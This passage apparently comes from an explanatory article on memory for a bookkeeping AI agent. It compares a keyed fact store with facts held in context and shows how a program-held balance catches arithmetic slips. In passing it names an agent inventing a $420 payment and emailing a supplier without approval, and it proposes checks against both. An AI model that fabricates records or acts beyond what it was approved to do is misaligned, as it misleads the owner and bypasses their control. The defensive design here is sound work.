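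For simple lookups, though, the context was as accurate as the keyed store as long as all the facts fit in the window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every fact it was asked for among 7,000, which nearly filled its window. Each question cost about a fifth of a cent with the keyed store and 57 cents with the facts in context. On questions that required combining facts, accuracy was 78.9% with the store but 31.6% with the facts in context.

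A stored value can also go out of date. If the owner moves bank charges from office costs to their own category in month 12, a search may return both the old rule and the new one. Leto marks the old fact as replaced but doesn't delete it, so the agent can tell what applies now and still answer questions about the past. This works only if the software detects that the two facts conflict.

Notes can also preserve a hallucination, such as an invented $420 payment to the printer. Leto links every stored fact to the messages it came from, which helps if the fact was a bad paraphrase. But if the model made up the payment in one of those messages, the linked message contains the same error.

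### What a program-held balance fixes

A program that only stores the balance the model reports would have stored $12,040 in month 3. A program that does the addition itself would have added the movement of $1,100 to the opening balance of $11,300 and stored $12,400. The table shows which mistakes the second kind of program prevents.

| Mistake | With a program that calculates the balance |
| --- | --- |
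| The model swaps two digits in a closing balance | Prevented, because the model doesn't write the balance |
| The model starts a month from the wrong balance | Prevented, because the program supplies it |
| The scaffold removes the latest balance from the context | Harmless, because the program still has it |
| The model overlooks a $50 payment | Remains, and every later balance is $50 too high |
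| The model reports an invented $420 payment | Remains, and every later balance is $420 too low |
| The model submits the same month twice | Remains, unless the program checks the month number |
| The model emails a supplier without approval | Remains |

The model can also swap digits in the figure it gives the program. If it reports March's movement as $1,010 instead of $1,100, the program's arithmetic will be correct, but the balance will be $12,310, which is $90 too low. Having the program add up the individual payments would prevent this error too, provided it can read them directly from the ledger.

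The remaining errors are easier to repair. The program keeps every month's movement, so correcting the movement for month 10 lets it recalculate all the later balances. An agent with only a notes file would have to find and change each balance separately.

Someone still has to notice the mistake. The program's arithmetic won't reveal it, but the closing balance normally shown on the bank statement can. If the program reads that balance directly and compares it with its own total, allowing for payments that haven't cleared, both the overlooked $50 and the invented $420 will show up as differences in the month they occur. The rule about emails needs a separate control, such as an email tool that sends nothing until the owner approves it.
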